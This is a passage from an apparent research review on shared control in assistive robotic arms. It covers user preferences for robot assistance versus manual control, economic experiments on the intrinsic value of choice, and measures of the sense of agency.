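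The order of the rounds may also have favoured manual control, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone began with half an hour of joystick training, then used the touchscreen version, and then repeated the task under manual control, already knowing how it went. The session lasted no more than two hours, so it can't show whether people would still enjoy spending 16 minutes on the popcorn task after a month. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied the preferences of people with mobility impairments in robot-assisted feeding, a task that owners would face several times a day.

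### Control as a preference for a different kind of help

*AssistDLO* (2026) suggests that some people who want control are objecting to a particular kind of assistance. It compares three ways of helping people who operate a robot to handle flexible objects such as ropes and cables. One improved what the operator could see but left all the steering to them. The other two affected the robot's motion: one took the context into account, and the other simply pulled the robot toward a target.

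Novices most wanted the steering help that took account of context. Experts most wanted the visual help and liked the simple pull least of the three. They felt they had put in more effort and been less successful with the simple pull than with the visual help. But users overall wanted the assisted versions significantly more than unassisted steering.

If the experts had been offered only the simple pull or no help, they might have seemed to value control above everything else. With more options, they chose help that made them better at steering. Kim's participants and the people in the grasping study had no such option. Styler's participants came closest to asking for this kind of help, since four of the seven who used the on-request system wanted information, such as whether the cup was properly centred over the jug.

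### Felt control and preference

People draw two claims from these experiments, and the better supported one is that users feel less in control when the robot helps more. This happened in all three of Javdani's experiments, although in the online experiment only one of the two comparisons with unassisted steering was significant. It happened with real robot arms and with a simulated robot, whether or not people liked the help.

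The preference for control over better performance may apply mainly to people who are steering the robot. Gupta and colleagues found that users of two feeding robots often felt in control without giving any commands. In the study of the sensor-timed robot, 11 of 15 relevant responses described a feeling of control when the robot seemed to respond to the person, as did 13 of 15 for the face-reading robot. Those users had no joystick, so the robot wasn't overriding their steering. Someone using a joystick can feel immediately when the arm moves in a different direction from the one they are pushing.

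The evidence that people prefer control to better performance is weaker. Kim's difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance, and the slight preference for less help in the grasping study was not significant. Styler's result is stronger, but it comes from ten fairly able people who all did the rounds in the same order. The feeding study found a preference for more help. Together, the studies show a trend in small samples and give good reason to doubt that users will always want whatever is fastest.

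The two studies can't show why people leaned toward less help when grasping and more when eating, because they also differed in their participants and in the methods they compared. Javdani suggests that the difficulty of the task was the reason, since people may give up control more willingly when steering is hard. Another possibility is that the feeding robot helped with movements the user wasn't controlling at that moment, such as turning the fork while the joystick was set to move it. That kind of help may be more useful, or it may interfere less with the feeling of being in charge.

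## When users want more assistance

Participants in Javdani's feeding study preferred more help than direct teleoperation gave them, as the researchers had predicted. In earlier experiments, people had wanted more assistance with difficult tasks even though it left them with less control. Picking up food with a robotic arm is difficult, so Javdani and colleagues expected people to feel most in control with the least help but still prefer the methods that helped more. Because they predicted this result, it supports their explanation more strongly than if they had explained it afterwards. But the earlier experiments were small, and difficulty is only one of several conditions that could make people want more help.

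### Difficult tasks and large gains

In one of those earlier experiments, *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input* (You and Hauser, 2011), twenty-two novices used a mouse to move a simulated robotic arm through cluttered spaces. The experiment compared five control strategies. In the two basic ones, users either controlled the joints directly or positioned the gripper and let the software work out the joint angles. The other three also kept the arm from hitting obstacles. The most capable of these was a motion planner, which searched for a safe path while the user operated the arm.

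People who had help with obstacles felt noticeably less in control than people using the basic strategies. But the motion planner completed tasks twice as fast as any other method, and its users rated it highly for safety, cooperativeness and overall satisfaction. They seem to have tolerated the loss of control in return for a large gain. However, each group had only four or five people, and each person used only one strategy, so no participant could compare the planner with the basic controls.

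Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a short 2012 paper, did make that comparison. Eight students controlled a robot by moving their own arm while a camera system tracked it. They had to grasp the farther of two objects, which was sometimes easy to reach and sometimes hard. The robot blended its commands with theirs according to its confidence in its guess about the target:

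confidence = max(0, 1 − d ÷ D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted target, and D is the distance at which confidence drops to zero. If D is 80 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 60 cm from the target and 0.75 at 20 cm. In the "timid" mode, help grew with confidence up to a limit, and the robot never took over. In the "aggressive" mode, the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

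When the robot was heading for the right object, all eight students preferred the aggressive mode on hard tasks. Eight people choosing at random would all agree less than 1% of the time. On easy tasks the students were divided, and some chose the timid mode because they felt more in control, even though it was slightly slower. Across all the tasks, including those where the robot headed for the wrong object, preference had a correlation of 0.66 with the difference in time, so time saved accounts for about 44% (0.66²) of the variation in preference.

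Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that task difficulty explains why You and Hauser found strong assistance better while Kim and colleagues found that users preferred manual control. But they judge difficulty by how much time the stronger assistance saves, so it is impossible to tell whether people want help because a task is hard or because the help is fast. Difficulty and time saved don't always go together. Moving an arm a long way in a straight line is easy but slow, and a robot may be no quicker than its user at a difficult task such as a delicate grasp.

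### Handing over the planning

People can also let a robot decide who does what. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) studied this in a laboratory version of a factory. Twenty-four students and young professionals each led a team with a human assistant and a mobile robot. Each team had to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could only fetch, no two members could use the same workstation at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

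Each participant led the team three times. In one version they assigned every job, in another they picked their own jobs and the robot assigned the rest, and in the third the robot assigned every job. The order of the versions varied between participants. In all three, the robot decided the order of the jobs.

Planning took an average of 315 seconds when participants assigned all the jobs, 108 seconds when they picked only their own, and 30 seconds when the robot assigned them all. The robot's plans were also faster to carry out, with assembly taking an average of 520 seconds, compared with 582 for the participants' plans. Planning and assembly together took about 15 minutes when the participant was in charge and about 9 minutes when the robot was.

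In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, participants most wanted to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, and least when they had to assign them all themselves. The team had expected people to like picking their own jobs best. The fully automatic version differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.001). But one participant found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some wanted the robot to assign the jobs with people able to overrule it.

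This is the strongest statistical evidence that people will give up control, but the participants gave up only a scheduling puzzle that they had to solve on paper, which one of them called a headache. They still built the kits themselves, and the session lasted just 90 minutes. The researchers also point out that none of the participants had a job that a robot might take.

Gombolay and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's place. This time, who assigned the jobs made little difference to most of the ratings. If participants had simply been glad to avoid the planning, we would expect them to be just as glad to hand it to a person. Perhaps some were impressed by a robot that could plan.

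### Robot-assisted feeding with deliberate errors

Disabled people who use a feeding robot have more at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues invited ten power wheelchair users with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, to eat fruit from a fork held by a Jaco arm. The user always chose the piece of fruit, and the robot planned and carried out every motion. The four modes differed in who made the remaining decisions:

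- **Low autonomy:** the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit (vertically or tilted), when it should approach, and whether it should be level or tilted at the mouth.
- **Automatic pick-up:** the robot chose how to pierce the fruit.
- **Automatic timing:** the robot approached when it saw that the user's mouth was open.
- **Automatic transfer:** the robot chose the angle of the fork at the mouth.

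Participants tried each of the three automatic modes twice, once without a mistake and once with a deliberate error that the robot recovered from by itself. Nobody noticed the timing error, a five-second delay. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had over the meal, how much effort the mode took compared with full autonomy, and whether they would use it every day. Another eight people with impairments, aged 25 to 77, watched videos of an actor using the robot and answered questions online.

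Neither group's ratings differed significantly between modes. In-person participants leaned toward low autonomy for daily use, despite the effort it took. The online group showed no clear pattern. Its average intention to use the robot, out of 5, was 4.00 for low autonomy, 4.14 for automatic timing, 4.00 for automatic transfer and 3.57 for automatic pick-up, with margins of about half a point. Ratings were generally lower when the robot made a mistake, but not significantly.

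With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. It could detect a strong one, since the participants' ratings of two ways of giving the robot instructions differed significantly. They preferred speaking to it when eating alone and using a web page when eating in company.

The modes may also have been too similar for people to care. Each automatic mode took over only one of three decisions, and participants did not find that this reduced their effort. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether they would give up control for a large gain. Participants had used a fully autonomous version earlier in the research, but the researchers left it out of this comparison.

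Later papers nevertheless cite the study as evidence that users prefer control. Collier and colleagues cite it as showing that users prefer more effort and greater control. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot that makes more errors. The study's averages point in that direction, but the differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't establish either claim.

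Participants also said they would tolerate a lot of errors. On average, they would accept a robot that failed to pick up food about 30% of the time, or failed to bring it to the mouth properly about 25% of the time. At a 30% failure rate, picking up 40 bites of food would take about 57 attempts (40 ÷ 0.7). One participant said the robot's limitations wouldn't stop him from using it, because it "totally beats going hungry".

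Participants gave these tolerances in answer to a hypothetical question. They had seen each kind of error once, and the robot had recovered after a single try. Someone who watches a fork miss 17 times during dinner might be less patient. Another participant thought the automatic modes were better for most things unless there was an error, and suggested that after a failed pick-up the robot should ask him how to proceed.

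### Severe impairment and fatigue

People with more severe impairments plausibly want more help, since steering takes them more effort. Results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues appear to support this. Of their ten participants, the six classed as having higher mobility limitations gave significantly higher scores on what the paper calls autonomy preference than the four classed as having lower ones (p < 0.03).

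But the autonomy preference score combines the ratings of control, effort and daily use, so a high score doesn't mean someone wants the robot to decide more. The same six people also found the robot significantly more useful and had a more positive attitude toward it, so they may have liked it more in every mode, perhaps because they needed it more. If severe impairment makes people want more robot autonomy, the gap between the two groups should be larger for the automatic modes than for low autonomy, but the researchers found no significant difference of that kind.

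The p-value may also be too optimistic, because the researchers don't mention accounting for the fact that each person gave several ratings.

One participant, a man with an injury at the very top of the spinal cord, disliked going "step by step". He wanted to give one command, control the speed himself, and have the robot decide everything else. He preferred more robot autonomy, but he would still choose the goal and part of the timing. Similarly, a disabled user of the sensor-timed feeding robot told Gupta and colleagues, "I'm in control of the meal", although the robot took no explicit commands.

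A larger study of disabled people found little demand for full autonomy. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested a Jaco arm with 24 wheelchair users aged 19 to 68 at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf. Twenty had limited use of their arms and hands, and three had none. The software suggested likely movements, shown as arrows on smart glasses. Users had a joystick, head movements or large buttons to accept a suggestion and drive the arm along it, or to switch to another. Everyone managed to move a box from a shelf to a basket.

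Afterwards, participants rated how much automation they would like on a scale from 0 (manual control) to 10 (full autonomy). The most common answer was 5. The other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants wanted to remain independent of technical devices, but they agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential given their physical limitations.

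This group wanted more help than direct teleoperation gives, but less than full autonomy. However, they had just used a system in the middle of the scale and had not tried manual control or full autonomy. The midpoint is also an easy answer for someone without a strong view. Some participants wanted the option of manual control alongside the suggestions, often because they weren't sure where an arrow would take the arm.

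The interviews that led to this project help explain the answers. According to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), people wanted time alone without a caregiver and wanted to always be in control of a robotic aid. They were also wary of fully autonomous robots because these might fail. A failure is a bigger problem when the user is alone than in a laboratory with a researcher nearby. Yet most people could control only one or two dimensions of movement at a time, so it would be hard for them to manage without help from the software.

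Other disabled people have been open to a robot that does more. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues showed an online video of a robotic arm that carried out a whole task once the user had looked at the right object. Of the 34 respondents, 14 had severe motor disabilities and the others were relatives or medical professionals. Seventeen said that they, or the person they cared for, would be able to use the system, and only three said they would not. However, the question was about ability rather than willingness, and only one respondent had ever used a robotic arm.

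There is less evidence about fatigue. Nejati Javaremi and Argall point out that pain or fatigue can change how much assistance someone needs during a day, and two of Fischer-Janzen's respondents said their limitations varied from day to day. Two of Goldau's participants found that controlling the arm with head movements caused stress and physical tension. These findings suggest that a fixed level of assistance won't suit everyone all the time, but they don't show that people choose more help when they are tired. To test that, researchers would need to ask the same people when they are rested and when they are tired. They could also let people adjust the assistance themselves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall did this in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016) with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries.

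### Comparing the conditions

The table includes the feeding and popcorn studies for comparison.

| Study | Task | Participants | Gain from more assistance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and Hauser | Reaching around obstacles in simulation | 22 novices, in five groups | Half the time | High satisfaction with the motion planner, but nobody compared methods |
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Hard grasps, robot's guess correct | 8 students | Faster for all 8 | All 8 wanted more assistance |
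| Dragan and Srinivasa | Easy grasps, robot's guess correct | The same 8 students | Little or none | Divided |
| Gombolay and colleagues | Assigning jobs in a team | 24 students and young professionals | 39% less time | Robot assigns everything |
| Javdani and colleagues | Picking up food with a fork | 23 non-disabled people | Faster, with less effort | More assistance than direct teleoperation |
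| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Being fed fruit | 18 people with mobility impairments, 8 of them online | No clear saving in effort | No significant difference |
| Goldau and colleagues | Moving a box to a basket | 24 wheelchair users | Not measured | Most often the middle of the scale, never the top |
| Styler and colleagues (2024) | Making popcorn | 10 power wheelchair users | 65% less time | 7 chose the joystick, 3 chose help on request |

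People mostly wanted more assistance when it saved them a lot of time or effort, and were divided or indifferent when it saved little. The popcorn study is the exception, so a hard task and a large gain do not always make people want more assistance.

Part of the reason may be that the popcorn participants had fairly good use of their arms. They also had to give up the part of the task that took skill, whereas Gombolay's participants gave up a chore and kept doing the building. Risk may matter too, since Yang and colleagues found that people wanted more control over household robots when a mistake could be serious.

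An experiment could separate difficulty from gain by slowing the robot on a hard task until it was no faster than the user. If people still wanted its help, they would be choosing it for the effort it saved them.

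## Whether people value control for its own sake

People who insist on steering a robotic arm may have an instrumental preference for control, meaning that they expect a better result that way. If the robot often reaches for the wrong cup, for example, steering is a more reliable way to get the right one. Someone with an intrinsic preference would keep control even if the robot did just as well, or somewhat better. Making the robot more reliable should therefore lead users with an instrumental preference to accept its help, but may never persuade those who value steering for its own sake.

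Robot studies rarely separate valuing control for its own sake from wanting it because it gives better results. One reason is that the robots make mistakes, as in Javdani's feeding study. Another is that users are still learning. Kim's manual group became much faster over three weeks, so a beginner who picks the joystick may reasonably expect to catch up with the robot.

Users may also care about something other than speed. The popcorn participants who preferred the joystick spent about ten extra minutes using it, but ten minutes matters little in a session they had already agreed to attend. They may have cared more about practising a new skill. To find an intrinsic preference for control, researchers need to know what result each person expects from each option and how much they value it. Economists have tried to do this with small decisions about money.

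### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to choose between two bets. One paid if the participant got a quiz question right, and the other paid if a partner got a different question right. Participants also estimated how likely each bet was to pay. A participant who only wants the money should bet on the partner if they rate their own chance at 60% and the partner's at 70%.

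Participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had acted on their own estimates and cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets. Owens and colleagues call this willingness to give up money the control premium.

In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to bet on themselves than people who judge the odds accurately and want only money. Overconfidence explains part of that difference, but only a desire for control can explain 34% of it. Researchers who don't ask robot users how well they expect to steer could therefore mistake overconfidence for a desire for control.

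Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a task closer to working life. The person with the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and the decision also affected other people's earnings. The researchers later measured how participants valued the monetary consequences of keeping and delegating the decision, to see how much value people gave up when they kept a decision they would have gained more by delegating. They found that decision rights had intrinsic value in addition to their instrumental value.

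### Refusing good advice from an algorithm

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let people delegate choices to a machine. Fifty participants first spent 120 rounds choosing between pairs of shapes. In half the rounds a correct choice won £10, and in the other half a wrong choice lost £10. The researchers told participants to look for a rule, if there was one. There was no rule, and every participant was right exactly half the time.

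Participants then did another 120 rounds in which they could let an "artificial advisor" choose. They knew that it was a computer algorithm, and they saw its success rate and its fee before deciding. The calculation for the rounds with a possible gain goes like this:

1. Choosing for oneself is worth £5 on average (50% of £10).
2. An advisor that is always right and charges £3 is worth £7, so anyone who only wants money should delegate.
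3. The researchers varied the offers and estimated the value at which each person would delegate half the time. The average was £8.15.
4. Subtracting £5 gives a control premium of £3.15.
5. Participants thought they were right about 57% of the time, so they expected about £5.67 from their own choices. Subtracting each person's own estimate instead of £5 leaves a premium of £2.50.

The average participant would let an advisor who was always right make the choice only if the advisor charged less than about £1.85. Participants delegated about 29% of the time, when the ideal was 50%. They turned down nearly half of the offers that would have made them better off and accepted only 5% of those that would have made them worse off, so carelessness can't explain the result.

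The corrected premium for avoiding losses was higher, at £3.53, but less reliable. The individual estimates vary so much (standard deviation about £7) that some must lie outside the range of offers participants saw. The amount participants actually gave up, around 70p per choice for both gains and losses, is more reliable.

On average, participants accurately judged how well they had delegated, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the participants knew they were losing money. But individual estimates correlated only weakly with actual performance (0.27 for gains and 0.38 for losses), so this conclusion holds better for the group than for each person.

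Participants paid to keep control of a guess between two shapes, which took no skill. However, in the second part they never saw the results of their own choices or the advisor's, so some may have doubted that the advisor was as good as its stated success rate. A robot's user may also doubt the manufacturer's figures. Keeping control because of that doubt would be a way to get better results, rather than a sign of valuing control for its own sake.

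### Putting a price on a choice that makes no difference

Freundt, Herz and Kopp avoided this problem in *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026) by having participants choose between two options they valued equally. It then shouldn't matter who chooses or how competent they are, so any money someone pays to choose must be for the choosing itself.

The first step was to find two such options for each person. Lottery A always gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. Lottery B gave a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize, which the software changed over ten rounds. If someone preferred A when the larger prize was 2,150 points and B when it was 2,250, the two lotteries were equally attractive to that person at about 2,200.

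In the second step, participants could pay to choose between their two lotteries or let an anonymous participant choose for them. That other participant received a fixed payment, so had nothing to gain from either choice. Let U be the value of either lottery, p the price of choosing and d the value of making the choice oneself:

value of choosing = U + d − p

value of delegating = U

U appears on both sides and cancels out, so a person should choose when the price p is less than d and delegate when it is more. The most they will pay to choose is therefore d, the intrinsic value of the choice. The software estimated d from ten more rounds at different prices, including negative prices, where participants received a bonus for choosing.

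The 1,422 people tested online would pay an average of 67 points, or 5% of the lottery's expected value, to choose for themselves. The typical preference was weak, with a median of 12 points, or less than 1%. About 54% would pay to choose, and they gave up 14% of the expected value on average. Another 27% would pay to have someone else choose, and they gave up 9% on average. The other 19% would pay nothing either way.

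The lotteries seem to have been equally attractive. Of the 743 participants who ended up choosing, 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. Freundt and colleagues excluded 370 people whose point of indifference they could not identify. They also acknowledge that people may have paid because they disliked random selection, not because they wanted to choose.

This is good evidence that some people value choosing for its own sake, but the average value is modest and lower than in the two 2014 experiments. Freundt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having removed other motives. The quarter of participants who paid to avoid choosing matter just as much for robot design, because they would be overlooked in an average.

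The prices were also unrelated to scores on standard questionnaires about self-efficacy, desire for control and belief in one's control over events. So we can't assume that robot users who say they like being in control will give up much for it.

### Delegating to a machine

People may feel differently about delegating to a machine, such as a robot, than to a person. Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with 195 people who could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person. The average price they put on choosing for themselves fell by half, to 33 points, a significant difference (p = 0.02). People seem to value choosing partly because it keeps another person from deciding for them. Unlike a coin, though, an assistive robot infers what its user wants and can get it wrong.

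*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, on hiring and on forecasting, in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI or a human. They underused both, even after learning that the delegates did better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The paper suggests that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to make one's own decisions.

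In other recent experiments, people chose to keep control over AI systems, but the results don't show why. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. Forty-four percent preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could accept or reject, and only 19% preferred a delegate that traded for them. Yet only access to the delegate significantly increased groups' earnings.

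Players could have rejected the delegate because it offered them no obvious personal gain, so their choice doesn't clearly show that they would give up earnings to keep control. Much of the benefit from one player's delegate went to players who weren't using it. Their earnings rose by 21.6%, while the evidence that the delegate helped its own user was only suggestive.

In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game with an AI partner. They mostly chose a partner whose behaviour they could set in advance over one with fixed or hidden settings. But they also judged the controllable partner more predictable and more effective, so people who only wanted a good result would have chosen it too.

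### From choosing to steering

In the economic experiments, participants make a decision with one click. A user who steers a robotic arm also carries out the decision, with continuous movements of the hand or head. The experiments are therefore better evidence about users who want to choose their next bite of food than about users who want to steer the fork.

People may value steering a robot more than choosing what it does because they can enjoy doing something themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, calls this the experiential value of human involvement, meaning what people get from taking part in an activity beyond its outcome. The sense of accomplishment that some participants in the popcorn study described seems to be an example. They might have felt much less of it if they had only decided when the robot should pour.

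But steering a robot is also work, and people give up control more readily when keeping it takes effort. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose from a menu of investments or have someone else choose. They were more willing to hand over the decision when they had to consider it first, even if they were experienced decision-makers. If thinking about an investment has this effect, the effort of dozens of mode switches could easily outweigh a modest intrinsic value of control.

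The stakes are also different. The 67 points that Freundt and colleagues' online participants paid were worth less than 7p. When the researchers raised the stakes in a laboratory, students paid an average of 43 points, or about 0.22 Swiss francs, and the median was zero, although the difference from the online group was not significant. Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* reports a separate laboratory experiment in which the intrinsic value of these rights depended on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether people faced gains or losses.

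The evidence conflicts on whether people value control over losses, such as a dropped cup of hot tea, as much as control over gains. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that people kept control as often when facing losses as when facing gains. But *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) found that having a choice made people more satisfied with their gains but not with their losses. Users might therefore enjoy steering a robot toward a snack but prefer that it handle the tea.

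It isn't clear how repeated choices affect people's desire for control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants became slightly less willing to delegate as the rounds went on, and the change was statistically significant for losses. But 120 choices between shapes are very different from a year of meals with a robot's help. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy may be like an ordinary good, which people value less the more of it they have. If so, a person who relies on carers for most things might value one more choice more than an online volunteer would.

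### An experiment with a robotic arm

Researchers could adapt Freundt and colleagues' method to an assistive arm. Wheelchair users who could benefit from one would practise fetching a drink until their times stopped improving. The researchers would then program the robot to match each participant's time and failure rate. Participants would watch recordings of themselves and the robot and estimate how often each would succeed. Anyone who still expected to do better than the robot would need more demonstrations or a correction like the one for overconfidence.

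Each participant would then get a series of offers, such as steering the arm and receiving 50p less, or letting the robot do it for the full amount. Some offers would pay people extra to steer. The researchers would pick one offer at random and carry out the participant's choice, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. A person who wanted control only for better results would give up no money to steer, because the results would be the same.

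Effort complicates this, because a person may value steering and still want to be paid for the work. The researchers could price the effort by asking how much participants would need to be paid to move a cursor on a screen, using similar joystick movements for the same length of time. Someone who would need 60p for that, and who would pay 40p to steer the arm, values steering itself at about £1. This is a rough estimate, because moving a cursor may be more boring than fetching a drink.

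A separate set of offers would measure how much participants would pay just to make the decision. They could pay to pick between two drinks they liked equally, and the robot would do all the steering whoever picked. A robot like Nanavati and colleagues' feeding arm would give participants the control they value if they paid to pick but not to steer, but it wouldn't if they paid to steer.

The researchers could then make the robot faster and more reliable in steps. Users who want control only for its results should switch as soon as they expect the robot to do better, after allowing for effort, while those who also value control itself would keep steering longer. Repeating the offers after a few months of use at home would show whether steering had become a chore.

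This experiment would need far more people than most robot studies have. The number depends on how much the prices vary between people, relative to their average. If they varied as much as when Freundt and colleagues' online participants could delegate to a person, about 64 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an intrinsic value. If they varied as much as in the coin-toss version, it would take about 210.

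## Sense of agency under robot assistance

Someone who likes steering a robotic arm presumably likes feeling that they are the one moving it. Psychologists call this feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects the sense of agency. A robot's help can weaken it even if the user's hand moves exactly as before. Javdani's participants felt less in control as the robot did more, but in laboratory experiments with cursors, help has also left the sense of agency intact or even strengthened it.

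### Feeling and judgement

Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes between the facts about who did something, the experience of doing it, and a considered judgement about who was responsible. Suppose a user pushes the joystick, the robot corrects the direction, and the gripper reaches a cup. The user and the robot both steered, but during the movement the user may have felt that they alone were moving the arm. If a researcher then asks, they might say that the robot did half the work, because they know that it helps.

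People can also have a sense of agency over a small movement and a larger goal at the same time. Haggard gives the example of clicking a button on a travel website to organise a trip abroad. The user of a robotic arm may feel less in control of its movement but more able to get a drink without a carer. Few experiments have studied agency over these larger goals, and experiments on robot assistance have mostly measured agency over the movement.

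### The comparator model

The best-known explanation of how the immediate feeling arises is the comparator model. For someone who pushes a joystick to the right, it works like this:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles of the hand.
2. A copy of the command goes to an internal model, which represents how the hand, the joystick and the robotic arm respond.
3. The internal model predicts the result: the stick will tilt and the gripper will move right.
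4. The brain compares this prediction with what the person then sees and feels.
5. If they match, the person feels that they moved the gripper. A noticeable mismatch weakens that feeling.

According to this model, help from a robot reduces the sense of agency when the arm moves in a way the user didn't predict, not just because it comes from a robot. If the robot helps the gripper toward the cup the user was already steering to, there is little mismatch, but if it pulls the gripper toward a different cup, there is a lot.

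The model is incomplete. When prediction and result match perfectly, the difference is zero, and it isn't clear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive feeling of control. People also seem to infer some of their sense of agency after the event. Haggard describes research in which pressing a key sometimes caused a tone. When a tone was likely, people perceived their key press as happening slightly later than it did, even on trials with no tone. When a tone was less likely, this shift occurred only if the tone sounded, so the tone must have changed how they perceived an action they had already taken. Similarly, a robot's user might feel that they steered well because the gripper reached the right cup.

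### Measuring agency by perceived time

Researchers can measure the immediate feeling of agency without asking about it by measuring when people perceive an action and its effect to happen. In the standard procedure, a person watches a rotating clock hand and presses a key whenever they like. A tone sounds 250 milliseconds later, and the person reports where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. In control trials, the key causes no tone, or the tone sounds without a key press. When people cause the tone, they report a later key press and an earlier tone than in the control trials, so the interval between the two seems shorter. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The effect disappears when the person's finger is moved passively instead of voluntarily.

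*Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) measured binding in 21 people. With an ordinary button, participants judged that the press happened about 18 milliseconds later than it did and the beep about 37 milliseconds earlier, a total shift of 54 milliseconds (calculated before rounding). The total was 41 milliseconds with a laptop touchpad and 96 milliseconds when they tapped their own forearm.

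But these differences only partly matched how much control users said they felt. Bergström and colleagues had 42 people play a simple shooting game with the same three devices and then answer three questions about their sense of control. Tapping the forearm scored higher than the touchpad on all three, as the binding results would suggest. It didn't score higher than the button on any of them, and the button scored significantly higher on one. Players also hit more targets with the button (96%, compared with 92% for the forearm), which the researchers suggest made them feel more in control.

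The study measured binding and ratings in separate experiments, so it can't show how closely they agree for an individual. But Bergström and colleagues cite several earlier studies that looked for a correlation between implicit and explicit measures and found none. They conclude that neither is enough by itself to judge the quality of an interface. Binding may be a less reliable measure when people work with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people worked together, but not when a person worked with a computer.

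The method is also hard to use with a robotic arm. It needs a single action with a single effect, but steering an arm is continuous. It can also take more than 20 minutes per condition. The robotic arm and wheelchair studies described below instead used ratings, which record people's judgement after the movement.

### Agency and the robot's share of the steering

Collier and colleagues tested how agency changes with the assistance level. Twenty-four people, most of them aged 30 or under, steered a robotic arm to a small can of tomato paste. They made five pairs of reaches without knowing the assistance level, which they set themselves with a dial in another part of the study. The second reach in each pair had an α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and each person experienced all five. After each pair, participants said which reach had involved more help. They also rated four statements about the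 second reach, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm," on a five-point scale.

Most people noticed when α differed by 0.2 or more between two reaches, but most judged the reaches to be equal when α differed by only 0.1. Agency ratings fell on all four statements as α rose, mostly between 0.25 and 0.75. Ratings at 0 and 0.25 did not differ significantly, and neither did those at 0.75 and 1.

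The overall decline is clear, but the statistical test treats answers at different levels as if they came from different people. This usually makes a test less sensitive, so it could have missed a small loss of agency at 0.25.

The low ratings at α = 1 were also accurate, since the joystick then controlled only the arm's speed.

The joystick in this study had three axes, enough to move the gripper in every direction the task required, so participants never had to switch modes. The robot's assistance therefore couldn't spare them that work. People might be more willing to credit themselves with a movement if the robot had taken over something tedious, such as mode switching.

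### Does better performance reduce agency?

Collier and colleagues also found that people reported more agency when the arm took a longer path to the can (r = 0.52), which they describe as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But the assistance level (α) affects both path length and agency. The robot always steered straight toward the can, so a higher α almost automatically shortened the path, and it also reduced people's sense of agency. Path length and agency would therefore probably be correlated even if neither affected the other.

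This could explain the entire correlation. The published test statistics imply that the assistance level accounts for 43% to 65% of the variation in the ranked answers to the four statements. If the relationship is close to a straight line, that corresponds to correlations of about −0.65 to −0.80. Suppose the assistance level has a correlation of −0.75 with agency and −0.70 with path length. We would then expect agency and path length to have a correlation of

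(−0.75) × (−0.70) = 0.525

even if, at any given level of assistance, people who took longer paths felt no more in control than anyone else.

The p-value for the correlation, about one in a billion, is also too small, because it was calculated as if the 120 data points were independent, but they appear to be five from each of the 24 participants. If they contained only as much information as 24 independent points, the p-value would be about 0.01. The correlation would still be significant, so the shared cause is the more serious problem.

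The study shows that raising the assistance level α on this robot shortens paths and weakens the sense of agency, but not that efficient movement in itself makes people feel less in control. Testing that would require comparing reaches made at the same assistance level. Among people steering without help, those who steer badly might well take longer paths and feel less in control, in which case efficiency and agency would rise together. Some reaches with a lot of assistance also had both a nearly ideal path and an agency rating above the midpoint.

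### The disagreement angle

Asking people to rate their agency after every movement isn't practical in everyday use. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest a substitute that a robot could calculate while it moves: the angle between the direction in which the user is steering and the direction in which the arm goes. They call it the disagreement angle:

θ = arctan2(|output × user command|, output · user command)

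The first term is the size of the cross product of the two commands, and the second is their dot product. In the earlier blending example, the user's command was (1, 0), the robot's was (0, 1), and an α of 0.6 gave an output of (0.4, 0.6). For these values:

|output × user command| = |0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 1| = 0.6

output · user command = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

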